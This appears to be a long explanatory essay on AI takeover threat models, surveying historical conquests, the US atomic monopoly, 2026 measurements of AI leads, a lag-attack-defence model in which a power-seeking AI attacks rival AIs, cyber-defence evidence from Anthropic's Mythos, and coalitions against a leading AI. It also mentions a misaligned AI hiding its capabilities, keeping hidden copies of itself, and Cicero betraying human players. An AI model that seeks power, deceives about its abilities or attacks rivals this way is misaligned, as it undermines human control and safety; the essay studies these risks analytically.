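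The critic has the better case on Peru, because without the epidemic Pizarro would probably have met a united empire under an experienced ruler. For Mexico, Macmillan gives smallpox as much weight as Spanish arms and strategy, though Cortés had already shown how much he could gain by taking hostages and making alliances. Afonso's campaign is the only one of the three that relied on technology and skill without the help of an epidemic, and it produced a chain of fortified ports rather than an empire.

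For AI, the most useful detail is who did the fighting. Kokotajlo suggests picturing a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers. The AI would have to be better than its opponents at finding people with grievances and keeping their trust for as long as it needs them.

### A four-year monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For four years, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it didn't take over the world. It couldn't even stop the Soviet Union from installing friendly governments across eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin for almost a year.

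Part of the explanation is that the weapon was scarce. The Americans had at most a few dozen bombs until 1948, and propeller bombers would have had to carry them deep into Soviet territory. In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The advantage was also narrow. The Soviet army remained the strongest in Europe, and the bomb gave the Americans no allies inside the Soviet government and no way to take control of it.

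A lead must also last long enough to be turned into control. Pizarro's successors needed forty years to finish their conquest, and the Incas never closed the gap in ships, steel and guns in that time. The Americans would have had only four years to build an arsenal, threaten or fight a war, and set up some means of lasting control.

The Americans also never seriously tried. In his book, Bostrom thinks the United States might have used its monopoly to create a singleton, either by threatening to destroy any rival's nuclear programme or by bargaining for a strong world government. He lists reasons why people in that position hold back, including moral limits, doubt about whether the plan would work and quarrels within the group. An AI might have none of these reasons. If its leaders' reluctance was the main thing that restrained the United States, the monopoly is poor evidence that a future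 AI with a similar lead would fail.

Kokotajlo uses the same episode to show how slowly rivals catch up. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. Four years of industrial-era progress would take about five months at ten times the speed, and two weeks at a hundred times.

### The case against quick victories

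Military scholars tend to be more sceptical than AI researchers about what a technological lead can do. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, Weisiger assumes that some country builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) and asks how much it would help that country win wars. Weisiger expects real advantages but few decisive ones.

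Opponents in war make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose. In 1940 Germany beat France with a brilliant deception, but if the Allies had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army in the Ardennes. An AI might choose the best available gamble and still lose. Weisiger adds that a motivated enemy could exploit an AI's blind spots.

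Speed also has limits. Soldiers in Ukraine have countered drones with jamming equipment and simple nets. In a war between well-armed opponents, no machine survives for long, so the army with the better AI can fight only as fast as its factories replace its losses. Nuclear weapons protect the states that own them because they are easier to hide and launch than to find and stop, and a single one that gets through could do intolerable damage.

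Victory may not bring control. The United States had all the military power it needed in Afghanistan and Iraq and still couldn't impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would bring hegemony, given how often nuclear powers have struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons.

Kokotajlo's two essays predate the paper but contain a partial reply to it. Most of Weisiger's examples involve opponents with similar technology, while Kokotajlo's claim is about gaps of thirty years or more. Weisiger accepts that modern armies crush outdated ones, as in Iraq in 2003, and that AI would widen this gap. The conquistadors also won through politics, which Weisiger treats mainly as an obstacle to the conqueror. A nuclear arsenal deters foreign armies, but it would do much less against an AI that works through a state's own officials, companies and computers.

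Weisiger's claim that keeping critical computers off the internet would protect them from an AI is weaker, because the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges that were not connected to the internet. His point about factories is more convincing. An AI needs machines to do anything by force, and the lead may run out before they are built. So he is probably right that if two great powers were a few months apart, neither could quickly conquer the other. His argument applies less well to an AI that has escaped its owner, because he assumes throughout that AGI is a tool of the state that built it.

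### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how the leading country could end up with nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms. The argument sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent it.

Countries that grow exponentially at the same rate keep their shares of world output, so Forethought's argument needs superexponential growth, the case of p above 1 in the growth law that measured Bostrom's leads. Today an economy can't use its output to make more workers quickly. If AI and robots can do all the work, output buys more labour, which produces more output, and the loop speeds up. Forethought uses this formula:

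Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. An economy that follows this formula grows at a rate of k times its size, which is the case p = 2. If one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the rest of the world trades as a second bloc with 40%, the larger bloc grows 1.5 times as fast at first. Under the formula, the larger bloc's output becomes infinite at a finite date. Its share of world output is 67% halfway to that date, 86% at nine tenths of the way and 98% at 99% of the way.

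The formula also shows why the leader needs more than half of world output. The United States produces about 25%, and if all other countries traded freely with one another, they would outgrow it. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise the US share above half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

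Leaving world trade would be expensive for any country because it would have to rebuild supply chains that run through many countries, such as the one for advanced chips. Forethought gives an example in which a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third of its previous level. But if economies soon double every year or faster, a country might accept such a loss because it would recover quickly, and it could use the threat of leaving to get better terms.

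The hardest objection is that followers copy. Countries behind the frontier, such as Japan and later China, have grown much faster than the United States by adopting technology invented elsewhere. Copying would probably become more profitable after AGI. American AI would be most useful when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are abroad. AI companies competing for customers would end up teaching German workers, for example, to build better robots in German factories, which would leave Germany with the robots. Stopping this would take a large, coordinated government effort that would make the United States poorer. Forethought thinks such an effort could happen if a small group seized power and wanted dominance, or if an alliance extended today's controls on chip exports.

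A country with a large but temporary lead could make its position permanent by moving into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever claimed the rest would stay dominant even after others caught up in technology.

Forethought also considers whether a single company could succeed, which it thinks less likely but "strikingly plausible". The company would need more than half of the world's machines, buildings and other physical capital, which are worth about $400 trillion in total. If it started with $1 trillion and its machines could build copies of themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought estimates one doubling a year just after AGI, and at that rate the company would need more than eight years. Forethought later judged faster doubling more plausible if AI first improves its own software a great deal.

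Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. The post's argument also depends on the leader's economy eventually doubling every couple of years or faster. The peaceful route is therefore slower than a software intelligence explosion, so followers have more time to copy the leader and governments have more time to object.

### Leads in 2026

The best public data on AI leads compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by looking back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight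 model, was 177 days behind.

These figures depend on when companies release their models. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of general ability, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

The gap is longer for hacking, which matters directly in a struggle for control. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July the British government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The two groups used different tests, so these figures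 don't show that the gap has widened since the summer.

The order at the top changes every few weeks. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 28 October (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then overtook it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS (*Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). Google released its next model, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November, and it came third with a score of 61, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The ranking also depends on the settings. The blogger thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leaders all tie at 62 if Fable 5.2 runs one step below its maximum effort.

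A company can recover from a much longer lag, as Google did. It had gone more than seven months without releasing a model above its cheaper Flash class. At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) rated Google's new model level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above the company's previous model of the same class.

A lead of three or four months is close to the shortest that Kokotajlo thought would be enough, but he was assuming progress a hundred times as fast as in the industrial era. If progress is ten times as fast, a four-month lead equals a little over three years of industrial-era progress. Nothing in his argument suggests that a lead of that size would be decisive.

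All these measurements leave out models that companies haven't released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would put open-weight developers further behind than the dates suggest. Google first gave Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, from thezvi, describes a rare case of a company publishing data on an unreleased model. OpenAI's chart shows how well its models predict text they have never seen, and there is a further gap between GPT-6.2 and its next internal model. The chart covers only the first stage of training, and no comparable chart exists for Anthropic or Google. Three companies whose public models look equally capable could be months apart in private, or the one that appears to be third could be first.

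### What shortens a lead and what lengthens it

Followers can learn from a leader's model without seeing inside it by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation explains part of the success of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. He put it at least four months behind closed models, and probably six. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought its results "impossible to explain through distillation alone", as quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Moonshot has only about 300 employees, and it had developed software to get more out of scarce chips.

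Small pieces of information also help rivals catch up. Forethought's post argues that OpenAI made o1, its first reasoning model, much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that it performed better with more computing power to think. Engineers who change employers take what they know with them, and spies and hackers can steal unpublished information. Governments that can't catch up might also sabotage a rival to keep its lead short.

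A leader can try to keep its lead by withholding its best models. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, though its stated aim was to protect the public. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Withholding the model also kept rivals from copying its answers. Still, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about five months later anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities. The researchers work for Anthropic and were assessing a competitor, but their timing roughly agrees with the gaps that Epoch AI and the British institute measured.

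Computing power is harder to copy. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Chinese companies have made up some of the difference by renting chips in other Asian countries, but the American government has recently tightened its rules on such renting. Western companies have also become better at preventing distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an estimate that these changes could widen the Chinese lag to nine months, from between three and six. That is a projection, and Kimi K3 surprised people who had made similar ones. Days before its release, the research firm SemiAnalysis had said that Chinese laboratories had too little computing power to reach the frontier.

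Bostrom's point that an AI keeps secrets better than a company would matter most once AI systems do the research. In a comment under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one reader argues that even a small nation could then outgrow the world, provided it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But AI researchers can also be stolen by copying their weights. The thief would then need only enough computers to run them, whereas a spy who stole a human laboratory's files would still need people able to use them.

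## Attack before defence: the lag-attack-defence model

Whether a three-month lead is long or short depends on what the leader can do in three months. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare the lead with the time an AI needs to prepare an attack and the time its rival needs to prepare a defence. Their polarity problem is the question of how likely a single AI is to end up in control if at least one AI plans strategically and seeks power.

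### Which is ready first

The model uses four lengths of time.

- Takeoff time (TT) is how long an AI's takeoff lasts. Here the takeoff ends once the AI is acting on its own goals and could plan and carry out an attack or a defence, which may be well before superintelligence.
- Lag time (LT) is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out an attack. An attack is any action that permanently strips a rival of its power if the rival has no defence.
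- Defence time (DT) is how long an AI needs after its takeoff to plan and put up a defence.

The simplest version has two AIs. The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the follower defends as soon as it can.

Suppose the leader's takeoff begins on day 0. It ends on day TT, and the attack lands on day TT + AT. The follower's takeoff begins on day LT and ends on day LT + TT, and its defence is ready on day LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if its attack lands first:

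TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

TT appears on both sides, so it cancels:

AT < LT + DT

If the leader can attack before the follower can defend, one AI ends up in control; otherwise, both survive. A follower that can defend as fast as the leader can attack still loses, because it starts later. To survive, it must be faster by more than the lag.

If an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 10 days and the lag is 60 days, the attack lands 40 days before the defence is ready, whether the takeoff lasts a week or five years. This contradicts Bostrom's view that a 60-day lead would be overwhelming in a week-long takeoff and nearly worthless in one lasting decades. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also reject his claim that a takeoff that starts slowly and then speeds up helps the leader.

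The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because TT cancels only if both AIs have the same TT. The lag is effectively 30 days longer if the follower's developers add safety constraints that lengthen its takeoff by 30 days, and 30 days shorter if the follower copies published methods and finishes its takeoff 30 days faster.

Speed also affects attack and defence times, since an AI that is already very advanced when its takeoff ends will need less time for both. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example with an attack time of 100 days, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, in which the leader wins by one day. If a shortage of computing power or other resources makes both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack lands after 150 days and the defence is ready after 126, so the follower survives. They therefore suggest limiting AIs' access to resources. If AIs then became five times faster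 at both, the attack would take 30 days, but the follower's defence would not be ready until day 66 because the lag would still be 51 days. A fixed lead is therefore a bigger advantage when AIs are faster, even if attack and defence speed up equally.

### Putting numbers in

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways of working with guesses. One is to rank the lag, the attack time and the defence time by length. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, which is the case in four of the six possible rankings. In the other two, the attack takes longest, and the result depends on whether the lag and the defence time add up to more than the attack time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months and attacks and defences that take days. This person gives the four winning rankings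 a combined probability of 92%, so their probability of a single winner is at least that high.

The other way is to give each quantity an average and a standard deviation, which measures how far it typically falls from the average. The leader wins if its margin, LT + DT − AT, is above zero. If the three quantities are independent and follow bell curves, the margin also follows a bell curve, and its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of the three variances.

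In the first example, the averages are 60 days for the lag, 6 for the attack and 3 for the defence, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1. The average margin is 57 days, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 1 + 1), or 3.3 days. A margin of zero is 17 standard deviations below the average, so the leader is almost certain to win. In the second example, the averages are 15 days for the lag, 30 for the attack and 3 for the defence, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The average margin is −12 days, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1), or 4.4 days. The leader wins only if the margin is at least 2.75 standard deviations above its average, which has a probability of about 0.3%.

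The arithmetic is right, but both results are nearly certain only because the standard deviations are very small. It is hard to see how anyone could predict the length of an unprecedented attack to within a few days. The table repeats the second example with more uncertainty about the attack time and adds three cases with a lead of about three months, close to the measured gap between the best open-weight and closed models. Figures after ± are standard deviations.

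| Case | Lag (days) | Attack (days) | Defence (days) | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | Nearly 100% |
| Second example | 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | 0.3% |
| Second example, attack time less certain | 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 15 | 3 ± 1 | 22% |
| Three-month lead, two-month attack | 90 ± 15 | 60 ± 20 | 14 ± 5 | 96% |
| Three-month lead, four-month attack | 90 ± 15 | 120 ± 20 | 14 ± 5 | 27% |
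| Three-month lead, six-month attack | 90 ± 15 | 180 ± 30 | 14 ± 5 | 1% |

With the same lead and the same defence, the chance of a single winner ranges from 1% to 96%, depending on the attack time. So measuring leads more precisely, as observers of the AI companies do, does little to predict whether there will be a single winner until someone can also estimate the attack time to within a month or two.

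### When an attack is worth the risk

A leader that can win might still choose not to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next assume that each AI maximises its expected utility, meaning that it multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. Let p be the leader's estimate of its chance of success, and let V, F and N be the values it places on victory, a failed attack and not attacking. It attacks if

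pV + (1 − p)F > N, which is the same as p > (N − F)/(V − F)

Suppose the leader values victory at 100 and not attacking at 40. If a failed attack would leave it with 30, it attacks whenever its chance of success is above about 14%. If its rivals would punish a failed attack severely, making failure worth −100, its chance must be above 70%. If failure would leave it no worse off than not attacking, any chance of success is enough.

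A leader may attack even when a single winner is unlikely. In the second example, a leader with a 0.3% chance of success would still attack if it valued failure at 39.9, because it would then need a chance of only 0.17%.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a failed attack to leave the attacker worse off, since rivals can strike back or refuse to trade. The attacker should lose more if the AIs have different strengths and so gain more from trading with one another. Controlling the world would also be worth less to an AI that cared much less about the distant future than about the present. In the example, lowering V from 100 to 50 raises the chance of success the leader needs from 14% to 50%.

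The follower's decision is easier. An attack would destroy it if it had no defence, and building a defence takes only some effort. So it almost always tries to build one, even if it thinks it probably won't finish in time.

They also suggest giving AIs less information about one another's abilities, so that a leader is less sure of winning. Many political scientists, however, believe wars are less likely when each side knows how strong the other is. But that view relies on the two sides using what they know to reach a deal, and the model assumes they can't.

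### Not knowing who is ahead

If the follower can also attack, its attack lands on day LT + TT + AT. It succeeds only if the leader's defence isn't ready by then, so AT + LT must be less than DT. This condition is much harder to meet than the leader's, and the leader may destroy the follower first. So Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that a follower who knows it is behind will nearly always defend.

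If neither AI knows which of them is ahead, each has less reason to attack, because it may be the follower and fail. Each also has more reason to defend itself, because its rival may be ahead and about to attack.

Some invented values show how much difference this makes. As before, victory is worth 100, not attacking 40 and a failed attack 30. Defending and surviving is worth 38, and being destroyed is worth 0. The chance that a leader's attack beats a follower who defends is q. An AI that knows it is ahead attacks if q is above 14%. An AI that thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind, and expects its rival to attack if ahead and defend if behind, gets on average 15 + 35q from attacking and 38 − 19q from defending, so it attacks only if q is above 43%.

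Uncertainty therefore protects a balance when the outcome of an attack is in doubt. But when q is 92%, as in the earlier illustration, the AI still attacks, because its defence would probably fail if it turned out to be behind. Companies today already face some of this uncertainty because they keep their newest models private for a while.

### More than two AIs

To end up in sole control, the leader has to defeat every rival. If each attack has a 92% chance of success and the results are independent, its chance of defeating all of them is 66% with five rivals and 43% with ten. It must also divide its resources among the attacks, so each takes longer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the leader has more reason to defend when it has more rivals, since any of them might attack it.

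The results are unlikely to be fully independent, because a single flaw may bring down every rival that runs the same software. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore favour a more varied population of AIs, but admit that variety makes it harder for one method to align them all with human interests. More AI projects would also shorten the lags, but would make it harder for humanity to agree never to build power-seeking AIs.

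Rivals that are far behind add very little protection. If an attack takes 60 days and three rivals trail the leader by 30, 100 and 300 days, the last two will still be in their takeoffs when the attack lands, so only the closest has any chance to defend itself. A race with ten companies could therefore be as unstable as a race with two.

### What the model assumes

The simple model treats outcomes as certain, so an attack always succeeds if it lands even a day before the defence is ready and always fails if it lands a day after. If the chance of success rose gradually with the attacker's advantage in strength, it would matter how much stronger the leader had become when it attacked, and so would the shape of the takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge this, so their disagreement with Bostrom rests on the assumption that outcomes are certain. As a next step, they suggest probabilistic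 models of conflict, in which the chance of success does rise gradually.

The model also assumes that a finished defence stops every attacker permanently. This favours the follower too much, because the leader will keep improving and a defence that works today may fail three months later. The model's definition of an attack favours the leader just as much, because an AI that has hidden copies of itself on computers around the world might recover from an attack that the model treats as final.

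The model has only one round. If a leader could attack repeatedly without losing anything when it failed, with an independent 0.3% chance of success each time, it would have an even chance of winning after about 230 attempts. Repetition can also restrain a leader, because a leader that spends its time preparing an attack may have no defence against a counterattack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rank a failed attack nearly as high as a successful defence, which makes sense only if no counterattack follows.

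The two AIs can't strike a bargain either. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein justify this with a commitment problem, because the leader can still attack afterwards no matter what the follower gives up. They accept that a leader that gained enough from trade might keep its word, and that this would make a balance more likely.

They also think the model shouldn't be used for a war between AIs and humans. People have no takeoff, so there is no natural way to measure how far they lag behind. The model is also based on hacking, where a single attack might destroy an AI and a single defence might keep it safe, whereas taking power from humanity would probably look more like a conventional war. So if the model points to a balance among AIs, we can't directly conclude from that whether people would have any power.

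### How the balance changes with scale

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect defence to take longer than attack, based on research into hacking. That research includes *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), in which Garfinkel and Dafoe find that as both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first and defenders later.

Their model of hacking imagines software with N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, both at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so as long as neither A nor D exceeds N, the expected number is

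A × (N − D)/N

If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, it can expect 2.5. If each finds nine, the number falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, but later the defender has found nearly all of them, so little is left to exploit.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in invasions. A small army can't guard a whole border, so the attacker masses its troops at a gap. A large army can guard every point, and defenders have a natural advantage in an even fight. The Allies succeeded in Normandy in 1944 partly because German forces had to spread out over many possible landing places. With far more troops on both sides, the Germans could have comfortably defended every landing place.

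Better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more investment by both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think the short-term effect of automation is unclear, and that defenders could win decisively in the long run if they found flaws faster than programmers created new ones. Defenders would also benefit if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's result supports the lag-attack-defence model less than it may seem to, because they measure how much each side has to invest, while the model depends on how long each side takes. A defence could require ten times as much investment as the attack and still be ready sooner. Their simplest model also assumes that defenders repair a flaw as soon as they find it.

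### Building defences in advance

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to deliberately shift the balance towards defence. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* calls for d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. His examples include vaccines, air filters and software that a computer has checked for errors by mathematical proof. He argues that free societies do better where attack is difficult, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example.

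In the model's terms, Buterin wants to lengthen attack times and shorten defence times. Starting defence early matters even more. If an attack takes 60 days and the follower is 90 days behind, the follower loses however fast it defends itself once its takeoff ends. It survives only if its defence is in place at least 30 days before then. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this a defence head start, and suggest that developers provide it by finding and fixing flaws in an AI's systems beforehand.

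One reply is that the attacker chooses the weapon, so the attack time is the time taken by its fastest method. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that striking first is necessary only where no realistic defence exists, so where defence is easier, building defences makes at least as much sense. But a hostile superintelligence would choose another area. If hacking takes 10 days and an engineered disease takes 100, vaccines that slow the disease attack to 400 days don't help the follower until its computers are also secure.

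Defences may also take too long to build. In January 2025 Buterin accepted that speeding up defence might not be enough if superintelligence arrived within a few years. He proposed legal liability for harm caused by AI and, if that wasn't enough, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Later that year he criticised *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI kills humanity, because the attacker's abilities grow enormously in it while everyone else's defences barely improve. His objection is fair if other people have AI nearly as good as the attacker's, but much weaker if the lag is longer than the attack time.

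Buterin himself doubts that a balance among superintelligences would last. In the 2023 essay, he wrote that it had taken constant, deliberate effort to stop any one group from dominating Ethereum. He feared that a superintelligence could pull ahead through recursive self-improvement and that nobody could then restore the balance. He also worried that, even if a balance lasted, humans might live in it as pets.

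### Mythos and the speed of repair

Hacking is the area with the best recent evidence on both attack and defence. In April 2026, *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained why Anthropic was giving Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. Anthropic judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old, and another was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long and wanted defenders to have access first.

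Outside tests support the claim that attacks are getting faster. Epoch AI compared about fifteen benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in turning known flaws into working attacks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to build a working attack on a publicly known Windows flaw.

Attacking a whole organisation is harder. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that, in researchers' tests, the model could attack a small, poorly defended system on its own once someone had given it a way in. The researchers couldn't tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

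Repair is much slower. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's first update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can use and many volunteers look after. The maintainers had repaired 75. Repairs took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious and confirmed that 91% were genuine, though only 62% were as serious as rated.

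Anthropic expected the number of repairs to rise, because maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and said it had probably missed some repairs. But it acknowledged that the main limit on security was now checking and repairing flaws, not finding them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found it strange that maintainers had repaired almost none of the flaws, and criticised the company for asking for trust without releasing the details. Anthropic withholds details of unrepaired flaws on the grounds that publishing them would put users at risk. This is standard practice in the industry, but it leaves outsiders unable to check most of the figures.

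Slow repair undermines the defender's advantage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model when both sides find every flaw. If there are ten flaws, their formula then leaves the attacker with none. But if the defender has repaired only 14% of the flaws it found, as in May, the attacker can still use 8.6 of the ten. Finding more flaws helps defenders only if they also repair them faster, and even then users have to install the repairs.

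Defenders do better when they control the software. In three weeks, companies used another Anthropic model to fix over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. A single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Anthropic sells security tools, so it has a reason to publicise these successes. CyberScoop points out that large organisations with old equipment and several layers of approval are likely to be slower.

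### What the head start achieved

The restricted release was a large-scale defence head start. Anthropic first gave the model to about 50 organisations, and in June it added about 150 more, many of them in areas such as power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) said the restricted release had given defenders "a window of time" to repair flaws before such models reached criminals. The window lasted about five months, until GLM-5.3 appeared, only about three months after Anthropic's prediction.

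Anthropic has since released the same technology more widely. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted organisations, while the public can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that limit what it will do in cybersecurity and biology. These safeguards protect people only from users of Anthropic's models.

A 31-minute attack and a two-week repair aren't a fair test of the model, though they suggest that AT is less than DT, in which case the leader would win however short its lead was. A working attack on one known flaw falls far short of permanently disabling a rival AI that runs in several data centres and has backups and engineers who can unplug it. No one has measured how long that would take. The two-week figure comes from volunteers fixing flaws that other people found, whereas an AI defending itself could write and install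 its own repairs.

Anthropic's motives also differed from those of the leader in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, which uses its lead to attack. Anthropic used its lead to help other organisations, including some competitors, defend themselves. A lead can make a balance stronger or weaker, depending on who controls it. A misaligned AI with a five-month lead would have no obvious reason to repair its rivals' software.

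Firefox could be a test of whether defenders can eventually win. Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws in it as an earlier Claude model had found two Firefox versions earlier. If stronger models find fewer serious flaws in each later version, Firefox is probably approaching the point where more investment favours the defender. If they keep finding hundreds, that point is still far away, even for software whose developers fix flaws quickly.

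## Coalitions against the strongest AI

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, every follower faces the leader alone, but followers could also join forces. Millidge doubts that self-improvement will be fast enough for one project to get far ahead of the rest, and argued in the same January 2026 essay that a front-runner able to beat its rivals one at a time would still lose to several of them together. On this view, the rivals can see the danger, so they ally against the front-runner, and a small group of powerful AIs persists.

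Millidge's model is the strategy video game, such as *Civilization*. A player with more land has more cities, more science and more soldiers, and so conquers more land. Against computer-controlled opponents, a good player eventually gets so far ahead that victory is all but certain. When all the players are human, the weaker ones understand that advantages compound, and they ally against whoever is growing too strong. Millidge says these games usually settle into two large alliances of almost equal strength.

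Millidge thinks a leader's advantage would snowball more among AIs than among human organisations. Companies and empires get harder to run as they grow, because their members pursue their own aims and exchange only about a word a second. The parts of a single AI could share one goal and pass data to each other at computer speed, so size would slow them down much less. If nobody resisted, a lead of a few months might compound into control, even without a sudden decisive advantage. In his account, coalitions prevent this.

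He admits that games make coalitions look easier than they are. Players can talk instantly and mostly care about winning, while historical rulers relied on slow messengers and wanted things besides power. Unlike players, AIs could also agree to divide the resources of space in proportion to their strength.

An AI can learn to make and break alliances. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes Cicero, which Meta trained to play the board game Diplomacy. Cicero would cooperate with a human player, then change its plan and betray them.

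### How long the rivals have

A coalition can stop the leading AI only while its members are together stronger than the leader, so they have to notice the danger and act before the leader overtakes them combined. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, their relative strength stays the same and the rivals can wait without losing their advantage. If growth is faster than exponential, the leader's share rises, so the rivals have limited time to act.

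Suppose a leader has 30 units of capability and four rivals have 17.5 each. Each AI's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size (p = 2 in the growth law), and the leader's first doubling takes six months.

| Months from the start | Leader | Each rival | Rivals it takes to outweigh the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 17.5 | Two |
| 3.4 | 42 | 21 | Three |
| 7.7 | 84 | 28 | All four |
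| 9.1 | 126 | 31.5 | More than there are |

For the first three months, any two rivals could stop the leader. After nearly eight months, stopping it would take every rival, and after nine months even all of them together would fail. The example assumes that the rivals work separately until they fight. If they merged their research at the start, they would grow as one AI with 70 units, and compounding growth would favour them instead of the leader.

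The leader's rivals might not know that they have a deadline. Companies keep their newest models private, and a misaligned AI has a reason to hide how capable it is. Wu offers some reassurance: rivals need only enough power to block the leader, which usually takes less time to acquire than the power to dominate. A breakthrough also takes time to turn into power. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945. This is convincing where domination requires factories and armies, but less so for hacking, where Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect an attack to be ready before a defence.

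Millidge concludes that even a company that knows it can't win the AI race has a reason to stay close behind the leader, because a shorter gap gives the leader less time to turn its lead into control. But racing also leaves everyone less time to make their systems safe. Measures that stop a misaligned AI from taking over would also stop a well-behaved one from disabling its misaligned rivals.

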